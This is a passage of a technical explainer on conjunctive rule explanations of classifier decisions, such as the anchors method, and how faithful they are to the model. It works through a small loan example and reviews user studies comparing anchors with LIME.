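# Conjunctive rule explanations of classifier decisions and their fidelity to the model

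## What a rule explanation claims, and three ways it can be true of a model

A conjunctive rule explanation justifies a machine-learning model's decision with a short statement of the form "if A and B, then class C". The model may be a neural network with millions of weights or a vote among hundreds of decision trees, and nobody can follow its working directly, but a loan officer or a regulator can check the rule against a particular case. Researchers produce such rules by querying the model on altered inputs, proving the rule by logic, training a simple model to imitate the complicated one, or looking for rules inside a neural network.

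*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives examples of rules for models built from 400 boosted decision trees. For a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, one rule was that someone who lives in the United States, is married and works more than 45 hours a week earns above that amount. For a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, one rule was that an unmarried black man with one to five priors, whose crime was not against property, will be re-arrested. Because race and gender are so prominent in the rules, Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the second model would be an unfair basis for bail decisions. The model may be unfair, but the rule describes a regularity in its outputs, and showing which attributes the model uses requires further evidence.

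### Classifiers, features and rules

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". The description is a list of features, such as age and income, each with its own range of values. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) calls the set of all combinations of those values the feature space. The classifier returns a class for every combination, including those that no data set has recorded.

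A predicate is a yes-or-no test on the features, such as whether income is above $50,000 or whether the word "not" occurs in a film review. A conjunction joins predicates with "and", and is true only when all of them are true. A conjunctive rule pairs a conjunction with a class. When the features are numbers, the rule defines a box in the feature space, and anyone can check whether a case lies inside it. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call rules with this property "explicitly scoped".

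Explanations that assign a weight to each feature don't include a condition for when they apply. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a sentiment model in which the word "not" had a positive weight in one review because it was part of the phrase "not bad". A reader who applied that weight to a review containing "not good" would predict the wrong sentiment. The rule "if 'not' and 'bad' both occur, then positive" avoids this mistake because it clearly does not apply to the second review.

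An explanation is local if it accounts for one decision and global if it describes the whole model. "What is enough to get a loan from this bank?" is a global question. "Which of this applicant's attributes were enough to get her the loan?" is a local one, and she must meet all the conditions of any rule that answers it. A decision tree provides both kinds of explanation. The whole tree is a global explanation, and the path from the root to the leaf a case reaches is a conjunction of tests that explains the decision in that case. When the model is not a tree, an analyst can train a tree, called a surrogate, to reproduce the model's outputs.

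### A loan model with four features

The rest is easier to see in a model small enough to check by hand. Each application to a bank records four yes-or-no features: whether the applicant is a homeowner (H), has a high income (I), has no past default (N) and has a guarantor (G). The model approves an application if

(I and N) or G

and refuses it otherwise. The form asks about home ownership, but the model never reads the answer. Suppose that 100 people apply.

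| Applicants | Homeowner (H) | High income (I) | No past default (N) | Guarantor (G) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | yes | yes | no | yes | approved |
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no | refused |
| 9 | yes | no | yes | yes | approved |
| 1 | yes | no | yes | no | refused |
| 15 | no | yes | yes | no | approved |
| 10 | no | yes | no | no | refused |
| 35 | no | no | yes | no | refused |

The model approves 53 of the 100 applicants and refuses 47. The four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations, but only seven occur here. All 38 applicants with a guarantor happen to own a home, and only two homeowners lack a guarantor. This overlap causes most of the problems described below.

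### Precision, coverage and fidelity

Write f for the classifier, A for the rule's conjunction (with A(z) = 1 when input z satisfies it), c for the rule's class and D for some distribution of inputs. With z drawn from D, the precision of the rule is

prec(A) = P( f(z) = c | A(z) = 1 )

and its coverage is

cov(A) = P( A(z) = 1 ).

If 40 of 100 applicants satisfy the rule "if homeowner, then approved", its coverage is 40%. If the model approves 38 of those 40, the rule's precision is 95%. In their examples, Ribeiro and colleagues set 95% as the threshold for an anchor, their name for a high-precision local rule found by sampling. A rule can meet this threshold even if the model doesn't use the feature the rule mentions.

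Fidelity applies to an explanation g that gives an answer for every input, as a surrogate does:

fid(g) = P( g(z) = f(z) ).

A surrogate could approve every homeowner and everyone with both a high income and no past default, and refuse everyone else. It would agree with the loan model on 98 of the 100 applicants, but it would use home ownership in place of the guarantor, the feature that determines 38 of the 53 approvals. Correlated features make such substitutions possible, and *How do I fool you?* (2019) notes that an explanation can reach perfect fidelity even when its features are entirely different from the model's. A single rule gives no answer outside its own region, so its closest equivalent to fidelity is precision, its agreement with the model inside that region.

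All of these numbers depend on D. If we draw inputs evenly from the 16 possible combinations instead of from the applicant pool, the precision of the homeowner rule drops from 95% to 62.5% (five of eight) and the surrogate's fidelity drops from 98% to 62.5% (ten of sixteen), even though the model and the explanations are unchanged. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that users may have to measure faithfulness again in each new setting. For example, an explanation of an animal recogniser can leave out marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

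An average also hides where the errors fall. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that a user who cannot tell which cases are which has no reason to trust either the explanation or the model. In the loan example, the homeowner rule is right about all 38 homeowners with a guarantor and wrong about both homeowners without one, so the 95% figure misleads a homeowner who has no guarantor.

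### Sufficient and necessary conditions

In logic, a condition is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome always occurs when the condition holds, and necessary if the outcome never occurs without it. Having a guarantor is sufficient for approval by the loan model but not necessary, since the model approves 15 applicants without one. A high income is neither, because the model refuses 11 applicants who have it and approves 9 who do not. "A high income or a guarantor" is necessary, because the model approves nobody who has neither, but it uses "or", so it is not a conjunction.

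Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define both notions as probabilities. Their probability of sufficiency is P( f(z) = c | A(z) = 1 ), which they show is equal to an anchor's precision. Their probability of necessity is P( A(z) = 1 | f(z) = c ), the share of all inputs in the class that satisfy the condition, also known as recall. For "has a guarantor" the two figures are 100% and 72% (38 of 53). For "is a homeowner" they are 95% and 72%. The second figure is the same because the approved homeowners and the applicants with guarantors are the same 38 people. By these measures, homeownership, which the model ignores, looks almost as good as having a guarantor, the feature that matters most.

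The word "sufficient" has two meanings in this literature. Ribeiro and colleagues put it in quotation marks and use it to mean sufficient with high probability for inputs from a stated distribution, while Marques-Silva uses it to mean sufficient at every point of the feature space. Readers who see the word in a report on a model should find out which meaning the writer intended.

Dasgupta and colleagues also define consistency, which is easy to mistake for sufficiency in an evaluation. Consistency is the extent to which inputs given the same explanation get the same class. Sufficiency is the same measure taken over all inputs that satisfy the explanation, including those given a different one. Suppose a method gives the explanation "homeowner" to the 38 approved homeowners and something else to the two who were refused. Consistency is perfect for "homeowner", since everyone given that explanation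 was approved, but sufficiency is still 95%. An evaluator who compared only the assigned explanations with the decisions would miss the two refused homeowners.

For a single decision, the counterpart of necessity is a contrastive explanation, which Marques-Silva defines as a minimal set of features whose values, if free to vary while the others stay fixed, can produce a different class. An applicant whose only favourable features are a high income and no past default has two such explanations, her income and her default record, because she would be refused the loan if she lacked either one. The sufficient rule for her approval contains both conditions. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) states that sufficient and necessary explanations are each incomplete without the other, and reports that many common explanation methods fail to identify either kind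 of feature reliably.

### Three standards

There are, then, at least three things a person might mean by calling a rule true of a model.

The weakest of the three is *fidelity on data*, which means that the rule and the model agree on inputs from a stated distribution, usually one that resembles past cases. *Whole-space sufficiency* requires more: the model must assign class c to every point x in the feature space that satisfies the rule's conditions, so that if A(x) = 1 then f(x) = c. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is a different sort of requirement because it concerns how the model produces its output. The explanation must describe the internal computation, and interventions on that computation must confirm the description.

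Perfect fidelity on data does not imply whole-space sufficiency. The rule "if neither a homeowner nor on a high income, then refused" covers 35 of the 100 applicants, and the model refuses all 35, so the rule's precision is 100%. Yet the model would approve a low-income tenant with a guarantor. The 100 applicants include no such person, and if guarantors in this population only back homeowners, ten thousand more applications would not include one either. To find the exception, someone has to invent the applicant and query the model, or reason from the formula.

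A rule that is sufficient over the whole input space has 100% precision under any distribution in which it applies at all. A rule that holds only for the current applicants can fail when the applicant pool changes. If the bank starts a scheme under which employers guarantee loans for tenants, that rule fails, while "if guarantor, then approved" still holds. However, whole-space sufficiency counts every combination of values, including some that could not occur, and Marques-Silva lists constraints on the possible inputs among the topics of current research for this reason.

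Whole-space sufficiency does not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness. The rule "if homeowner and guarantor, then approved" holds at every point of the feature space and covers the same 38 applicants as the guarantor rule, but it includes a feature the model never uses. The usual remedy is to require minimality, which removes home ownership from the rule. In Marques-Silva's terms, an abductive explanation is a set of the input's feature values that has whole-space sufficiency and would lose it if any value were dropped.

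A minimal rule can also leave out steps that the model takes. One of Marques-Silva's examples is a small decision tree for positions in noughts and crosses. For a certain input, the tree tests five features from root to leaf, but two of the five values guarantee the outcome whatever the other three are. Marques-Silva takes this to show that even decision trees, which have a reputation for being self-explanatory, need explaining. That is right for someone who wants to know what was enough for the result, and the two-condition rule is the better explanation for that purpose. But the tree carried out all five tests, so the full path, though redundant, is the accurate account of what it computed.

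### Same outputs, different computation

Even a minimal rule that is sufficient over the whole input space may not be mechanistically faithful, because two programs can give the same output on every input and compute it differently. One programmer could write the loan model as a program that checks whether I and N both hold, stores the result, and then approves if either the stored result or G is true. Another could write a scorecard that gives one point for a high income, one for no past default and two for a guarantor, and approves at two points or more. A guarantor alone is enough for approval, and an applicant without one needs both of the other points, so the two programs agree on all 16 inputs.

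Every rule therefore has the same precision and coverage for both programs, and any rule sufficient for one is sufficient for the other. An experiment that only submits applications and records the decisions cannot distinguish the two programs. However, "it checks whether income and record are both good" describes a step of the two-step program but not of the scorecard, which only keeps a running total.

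Changing a value inside each program can tell them apart. If we subtract one point from the scorecard's total just before the final comparison, an applicant with only a guarantor now fails, while one with a guarantor and a high income still passes. No change to the stored value in the two-step program produces that pattern. Even "the model never reads H" is a claim about mechanism. A third program could look H up, branch on it, and run the same test in both branches, so outputs can establish only that H never makes a difference to the decision.

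How a program reaches its decisions matters when someone edits it, even if another program currently makes the same decisions. If someone raises the scorecard's pass mark to three, a guarantor alone no longer secures a loan, whereas the two-step program has no pass mark to raise. For a fixed model with 16 possible inputs, the difference may not matter. But nobody can try every input to a model of realistic size, so "the same outputs" in practice means the same outputs on a test set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that of two models that look alike in testing, one may rely on features that generalise and the other on shortcuts that break when conditions change.

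Much of the research on explanations has nonetheless relied on outputs alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, traced this practice to what they call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Fidelity tests faithfulness to the model's reasoning only if that assumption holds. Jacovi and Goldberg state the assumption so that it can be scrutinized, and the two loan programs are a counterexample to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation produces the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its steps match the model's internal steps.

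Mechanistic interpretability is the study of those internal steps in neural networks. Barez and colleagues set two conditions for work to count as part of it. It has to deal with the network's internals, meaning its weights, activations (the numbers its units compute for a given input) or individual components. It also has to support causal claims by intervening on the network, for instance by switching a component off or replacing its activations with those from another input, and observing the effect on the output.

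Real networks, like the two loan programs, can behave the same but work differently inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two noisy networks, one whose units feed back into one another and one that is a plain one-way chain. Both have exactly the same relation between input and output at a chosen delay. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay can't distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording one interior unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network is being tested after about 17 trials.

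They also trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones in a binary sequence is odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units in each network whose activations, when transplanted from another run, make the output match that other run's at least nine times in ten. The set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. This result is weaker than the first in one respect, because equal accuracy on a task doesn't prove that networks give the same output on every input, but it comes from ordinary training rather than a construction designed to make the point.

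Even with access to a model's internals, more than one explanation can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. Many different sub-networks reproduced its behaviour without error, and two rival algorithms, tested as accounts of its computation, both got perfect scores on the standard intervention test.

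Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that a model has a single underlying explanation, which is its own computation over the representations it has learned. They may be right. The experiments of Méloux and colleagues are consistent with this view, but they show that current tests can fail to distinguish that explanation from competing ones. A claim of mechanistic faithfulness is therefore only as strong as the interventions used to test it, and it can hold for some inputs or tasks and not for others. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness in general this way.

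## How the anchors algorithm finds a rule

The anchors algorithm alters the input whose prediction someone wants explained, collects the model's predictions for the altered versions, and searches for a short conjunction of conditions that keeps the prediction the same. Ribeiro and colleagues call this conjunction an anchor because, while its conditions are true, changes to the other features almost never change the prediction. The search needs only the model's predictions, so the same procedure works on credit models, translation systems and image classifiers. For the same reason, it can test fidelity only on data, the weakest of the three standards.

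### The definition and the objective

Let f be the classifier, x the input and D the perturbation distribution, which supplies the altered inputs. D(z|A) is the same distribution restricted to inputs z that satisfy the conjunction A. Then A is an anchor for x if x itself satisfies A and

E[ 1( f(z) = f(x) ) ] ≥ τ, with z drawn from D(z|A).

The indicator 1(·) equals 1 when the model gives z the same class as x, and 0 otherwise. The left-hand side is therefore the rule's precision, and τ is the lowest precision the analyst will accept.

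How an input is altered depends on the type of data. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the values named in the rule and take all the other values together from a row in a validation set. For text, they keep the rule's words and replace others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words close in meaning. One of their examples is a system that answers questions about pictures. For one photograph, the word "What" alone was an anchor for the answer "dog", and the system gave that answer even when asked what floor the picture featured. A user who asked only sensible questions could easily have missed this behaviour.

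Nobody can compute the precision exactly for an arbitrary model and distribution, so the algorithm estimates it from samples and settles for a probabilistic version of the definition:

P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the accepted risk that the sampling has misled the search. Many rules can pass this test. A complete description of x always does, provided it fits nothing but x, and it is useless for the same reason. Among the rules that pass, the algorithm therefore looks for the one that applies most widely:

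maximise cov(A) subject to P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

An earlier version of the method, described in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), looked for the shortest rule instead. Short rules are usually broad, but not always. For example, "lives in Monaco" is shorter than "is an adult and has a job" but applies to far fewer people.

### Growing a rule one condition at a time

An input with 12 features has 4,096 possible conjunctions of its own values, and a 30-word review has more than a billion, so the algorithm cannot try them all. It starts from the empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one predicate at a time.

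In the loan example, the model approves an application if (I and N) or G. One applicant it approves is a tenant with a high income, no past default and no guarantor. To keep the arithmetic simple, D(z|A) here consists of the applicants, out of the 100, who satisfy A.

| Round | Rule | Applicants covered | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no conditions) | 100 | 53% |
| 1 | tenant | 60 | 25% |
| 1 | high income | 55 | 80% |
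| 1 | no past default | 60 | 40% |
| 1 | no guarantor | 62 | 24% |
| 2 | high income, tenant | 25 | 60% |
| 2 | high income, no guarantor | 26 | 58% |
| 2 | high income, no past default | 15 | 100% |

In the first round, "high income" has the highest precision, so the greedy version of the algorithm keeps it and drops the other three candidates. In the second round, adding "no past default" raises the precision to 100%, and the search stops with the same rule a reader would write from the formula. Adding a condition never increases coverage, but it can raise or lower precision. For example, adding "tenant" to "high income" lowers precision from 80% to 60%.

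Ribeiro and colleagues point out two faults in greedy growth. It cannot undo a bad early choice, and it ignores coverage, returning the first rule that passes. Their final algorithm is a beam search. In each round it keeps the B most precise candidates instead of one, extends them all, and records the passing rule with the largest coverage so far. It also discards any candidate whose coverage is no larger than the recorded rule's, because adding conditions cannot increase coverage.

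Maximising coverage can favour a feature the model does not use over the one that decides the case. In the loan example, one approved applicant is a homeowner with a low income, no past default and a guarantor. The rule "guarantor" has a precision of 100% and covers 38 applicants, while "homeowner" has a precision of 95% and covers 40. Both are anchors when τ is 0.9, and the objective ranks anchors only by coverage. The beam search therefore returns "homeowner", although the model does not use that feature. The greedy version returns "guarantor", the feature that decides the case.

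### Deciding which candidates to sample

Estimating a rule's precision requires querying the model, and giving every candidate the same number of queries would waste most of them on rules that are plainly bad. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate rule is a machine. One play means drawing an input from D(z|A) and querying the model, and the reward is 1 if the class stays the same and 0 if it changes. The goal is to identify the best machine in as few plays as possible, regardless of the rewards collected along the way.

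The method they use, KL-LUCB, comes from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan and keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate's precision. If a share p of a candidate's N samples agreed with the original prediction, the bounds are the smallest and largest values q for which

N · [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ β.

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a true precision of q fits an observed share of p. The number β grows as δ shrinks. At each step the algorithm picks the candidate with the highest observed precision and, from the rest, the one with the highest upper bound. It samples both and updates their bounds. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. In the loan example, the algorithm would stop sampling "tenant" and "no guarantor" after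 a few dozen queries and use the remaining queries on rules that could still be the most precise.

The beam search uses a variant that picks the best B candidates together. The algorithm then checks separately whether a selected candidate is an anchor, by sampling further until the candidate's lower bound rises above τ or its upper bound falls below τ.

Suppose that a rule is perfect and every sample agrees. If the algorithm considers only that rule and checks the data once, with δ = 0.05, then β is about 3 and the lower bound passes 0.95 after 59 samples. (A rule with a true precision of 95% would produce 59 agreements in a row less than 5% of the time.) The cruder Hoeffding bound used in the 2016 version would need 600 samples to reach the same conclusion. The real algorithm needs more than 59 because it has to allow for many candidates and repeated checks. A rule whose precision is close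 to τ needs far more samples than a perfect one. With τ at 0.95, the homeowner rule in the loan example, whose precision is exactly 95%, would be on the threshold, and no number of samples could reliably settle whether it qualifies.

### What the guarantee covers

Ribeiro and colleagues set B = 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95 for their experiments. They call these values reasonable and leave the effect of changing them to future work. With these settings, a returned rule is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to have a true precision of at least 95% under D. A rule that meets this threshold can still be wrong for up to one in twenty of the inputs it covers. Because the confidence is also 95%, someone who produces 1,000 anchors should be prepared for as many as 50 with a true precision below the threshold.

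The tolerance ε affects which candidates the search selects in each round, but not the final precision check. In any round, the search may prefer a candidate up to ten percentage points less precise than the best one, so it can miss a better rule. Because the beam search is a heuristic, the anchor it returns may not have the largest possible coverage. The precision guarantee covers only inputs drawn from D.

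The inequality does not guarantee that readers will understand the model's behaviour correctly, and whether they do has to be tested in experiments with people. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore claim more than the inequality supports when they write that anchors communicate this behaviour in a way that "virtually guarantees correct understanding".

Two cases are worth checking before relying on the 95% threshold. The first arises in Alibi, an open-source implementation, which sorts numerical features in tabular data into bins, such as quartiles. Even a rule that uses all of an applicant's features then covers other people in the same bins. The model may treat those people differently, so sometimes no rule can reach the threshold. Alibi then returns the best rule that failed, so a user has to check the reported precision rather than assume it meets the threshold. The second case is the empty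 anchor, a rule with no conditions. If a bank's model approves 96% of all applications, this rule has a precision of 96% and serves as the explanation for every approval. It is accurate but gives an applicant no information about her own approval. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this in their tabular examples by training on balanced data.

### The cost in queries, and how to reduce it

Ribeiro and colleagues report that each explanation in their paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. The models of 2018 were cheap to query. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, put the requirement at thousands of queries per explanation and estimate that the total time grows as

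k · n log(n) · log(n/τ) · T,

where k is the number of conditions in the final rule, n the number of features and T the time for one query. On their hardware, an anchor for a small neural network on income data took 0.23 seconds. An anchor for the sentiment that Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, assigned to a film review took 513 seconds, or more than eight minutes for a single sentence. Where the model sits behind a paid interface, every one of those queries also costs money.

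MAnchors saves queries by reusing rules from earlier searches. The anchors search passes through broad, imprecise rules before reaching a narrow, precise one, and the broad rules are often a fair starting point for similar inputs. MAnchors stores the rule the search reached at a precision of 0.8. When a new input is similar enough to a stored one, the program swaps each condition in the stored rule for its nearest equivalent in the new input. For instance, if "best" was the anchor for a positive review, it might be replaced with "nice" in a new text. The program then adds conditions in the usual way until the rule's precision reaches 0.95. If no stored input is similar enough, it runs the ordinary search and stores the result.

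| Task and model | Anchors (seconds) | MAnchors (seconds) | Speed-up | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, random forest | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11× | 54% |
| Income, neural network | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87× | 51% |
| Income, boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76× | 46% |
| Sentiment, random forest | 32.10 | 18.92 | 1.69× | 32% |
| Sentiment, Llama 3 (8B) | 513.06 | 58.70 | 8.74× | 87% |
| Images, YOLOv8 | 61.34 | 31.91 | 1.92× | 47% |

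The speedup is greatest on the slowest model, where it matters most, but the quality of the rules falls. For Llama 3, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and average length rose from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions, because a borrowed condition that fits the new input badly stays in the rule and more conditions are needed to compensate. With Gemma-2-2B, a smaller language model, on one set of film reviews, the search was 4.56 times as fast but coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13. Yu and colleagues call such changes modest, though this drop in coverage is nearly a quarter. They also ran their tests with δ = 0.6, which by the formula above requires only 40% confidence that a rule meets the threshold. At the original setting of 0.05, both methods would need more samples than they did in these tests.

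### Simulated users, and the comparison with LIME

The original experiments compared anchors with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), an earlier method by the same three researchers. LIME samples altered inputs around x and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to samples close to x. The user sees a few features, each with a positive or negative weight. LIME typically uses 5,000 samples for tabular data, according to *MaNtLE* (2023), a paper on explaining classifiers in plain language.

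Ribeiro and colleagues took three data sets (incomes, re-arrests of released prisoners, and loans from the website Lending Club) and trained three models on each: a logistic regression, 400 boosted trees and a neural network with two layers of 50 units. They produced explanations for cases in a validation set and measured how well a simulated user could apply them to a separate test set. With an anchor, the user predicts the rule's class wherever the rule holds and otherwise makes no prediction. LIME explanations have no stated region where they apply, so they simulated two kinds of user for LIME. A naive user applies the linear formula to every test case, while a tuned user applies it only when it gives a high enough probability, with the cut-off chosen so that precision matches the anchors'.

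| Data and model | Anchor precision | Naive LIME precision | Anchor coverage | Tuned LIME coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Income, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Re-arrest, logistic | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Re-arrest, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
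| Re-arrest, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans, logistic | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Anchors had a precision of between 93.4% and 99.7%, roughly the target level. The contrast with naive LIME is less informative than it looks, because the naive user predicts every case while the anchor user makes no prediction on at least 71% of them. For the neural network on the re-arrest data, the average anchor does not apply to 99% of cases. At equal precision, tuned LIME covered more cases in five of the nine rows and anchors in four. But to tune LIME, the researchers had to look at the test set, which a real user could not do, and the cut-offs ranged from 67% to 91%. The advantage of anchors in this experiment is that each explanation comes with a boundary that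 needs no tuning.

An anchor's low coverage matters less if a user sees several well-chosen anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues adapted submodular pick, which chooses anchors one after another so that each covers as many validation cases as possible that the earlier ones missed. For the boosted trees on the re-arrest data, a random anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten anchors picked this way covered about half.

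### The study with 26 users

The human test had 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. On the income and re-arrest data, each student looked through ten predictions without explanations, then predicted the model's answers for ten new cases. They predicted again after seeing one explanation and again after seeing two. The explanations came from LIME on one data set and anchors on the other. Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision here is the share of a student's predictions that were right, and perceived coverage is the share of cases for which the student made a prediction.

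| | Income: precision | Coverage | Seconds | Re-arrest: precision | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| One LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| Two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |

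The students also predicted answers to questions about two pictures. They were right 93.0% and 98.9% of the time with anchors, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME. They took about five and four seconds per answer with anchors, compared with nine and eleven with LIME. Afterwards, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

The speed advantage holds in every comparison, but the precision advantage fails on the income data, where a second anchor lowered precision from 100% to 87.4% and students with two LIME explanations did slightly better on both precision and coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues note the exception without explaining it. Students may have applied the rules to cases they didn't cover. After one anchor, they made predictions on 43% of the income cases, although the average anchor for those data covered about a tenth in the simulations. Either the researchers showed them unusually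 broad rules, or the students were also guessing from the ten examples they had seen.

Multiplying precision by coverage in the table gives roughly the share of all cases that students got right. After one explanation on the re-arrest data, that share was 54% with LIME, 24% with an anchor and 53% with no explanation. On the income data it was 61% with LIME and 43% with an anchor, but LIME users also got about 28% of cases confidently wrong, while anchor users got none confidently wrong. Anchors made people more careful, which is very useful to a loan officer who can refer doubtful cases to a colleague, but much less useful to someone who has to predict the model's behaviour on every case.

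### Later user studies

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates on film reviews and the same income data, with several changes to the earlier design. Students had to predict the model's answer for every case, with no option to abstain. The model was wrong on half of the cases, so that guessing the true answer would not help. The researchers also measured each student's accuracy before and after adding explanations to the same examples. Some tests asked about new inputs, and others about an edited version of an input whose explanation the student could see.

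Under these conditions, anchors raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points on the income data and 1.7 points on the reviews, but neither gain was statistically significant. LIME raised it by a significant 11.3 points on the income data and a nonsignificant 1.0 point on the reviews. The margins of error are around nine points either way, so the study cannot show that anchors don't help. It does show that the large effects reported in 2018 depend on letting people choose which questions to answer. One test item shows why. The model rated a review positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary" and made other changes, and the model rated it negative. The anchor did not apply to the edited review, because it gave a sufficient but not necessary condition for a positive rating.

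The gap remained when *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the test on new inputs with a trained program in place of the students, so poor reading by tired students does not fully explain it. After learning from 1,000 examples, the program predicted the model's answers with 100% accuracy from LIME explanations and 93.7% from anchors, compared with 81.9% and 75.8% for Hase and Bansal's students.

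The choice of questions in a study matters as much as whether people may abstain. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 438 people the decisions of a loan model with one of six kinds of explanation. Comprehension was lowest with anchors, at 23.0 on their scale, and highest with LIME, at 41.2. But the questions included which feature had the most predictive power and which factors pushed the model towards its decision, and LIME's chart shows this information while an anchor does not. The result on bias is harder to discount. The model favoured men, and people who saw anchors perceived less bias than those who saw four of the other five formats. A rule that gives sufficient conditions for one decision may therefore be a poor way to check whether a model treats men and women differently.

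In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people judged loan applications with advice from the model, which was right in five of the eight test cases. One group saw anchors built with a 95% threshold, along with each rule's precision and coverage. In the planned comparison, accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of assistance. Twelve participants described the rules as useful and easy to understand, while another twelve found them hard to understand and complained that they came without any reasoning. Low precision in the rules cannot account for this result. A rule that describes the model perfectly also describes its mistakes, without showing which cases are mistakes.

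Rules may suit some data and weights others. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared decision trees with linear weights as explanations of a whole model in a study of 340 people. Weights were more helpful for predicting the output of a wine-quality model, in which the features have roughly proportional effects, while rules were more helpful for a model that sorts edible from poisonous mushrooms, in which the effects are not proportional. People applied the rules well with the tree in front of them but had trouble recalling it afterwards. Anchors are shorter than a tree, so the finding about memory may not apply to them.

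### Limits that the inventors name

When an input lies close to the boundary between two classes, almost any change can flip the prediction, so an anchor has to fix nearly every feature. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom a model predicted to earn more than $50,000, with a probability of only 57%. His anchor fixes nine of his twelve recorded features: he lives in the United States, has low capital losses, is white, is listed as a husband, is married, is aged 29 to 37, is male, finished his education at high school and does blue-collar work. A reader can tell from the rule's length that the prediction was a close one, but the rule will hardly ever apply to anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be the better choice for such inputs, but warn that users may still apply its weights where they don't belong.

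Two anchors can also contradict each other. In the loan example, "if homeowner, then approved" has a precision of 95%, and "if past default and no guarantor, then refused" has a precision of 100%, but one of the 100 applicants satisfies both. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely because anchors are precise, and a short calculation supports this. Every input in the overlap is an error for at least one of the two rules, so if both have a precision of at least 95% under the same distribution, the overlap cannot exceed 5% of their combined coverage. Here that is 5% of 51 applicants, or about 2.5. When a conflict occurs, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold.

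Ribeiro and colleagues' last concern is the altered inputs. To explain why an image classifier predicted "beagle", they kept some patches of the photograph and laid other pictures over the rest. The classifier still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence when a dog's face appeared underwater, in the sky or on a human body. They take this as a sign that legs, for example, are less essential to the network than a person would expect, but concede that the images are "quite unrealistic". They add that anchors made this way do not support comparisons across images, and that a suitable perturbation distribution remains hard to find for some kinds of data.

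## How the choice of altered inputs changes the rule

An anchor's precision depends on which altered inputs the algorithm used to query the model. The examples so far tested each rule on the real applicants who satisfied it. Using that test, the search returned "homeowner" for a loan that depended on a guarantor. The published method alters inputs differently, which avoids this mistake but can lead to others.

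### Three ways to test one rule

In this example, an approved applicant has a home, a high income, a past default and a guarantor. The model approves applicants who have a high income and no past default, or who have a guarantor: (I and N) or G. Since she has a past default, the model approved her because of the guarantor. The threshold τ is 0.90.

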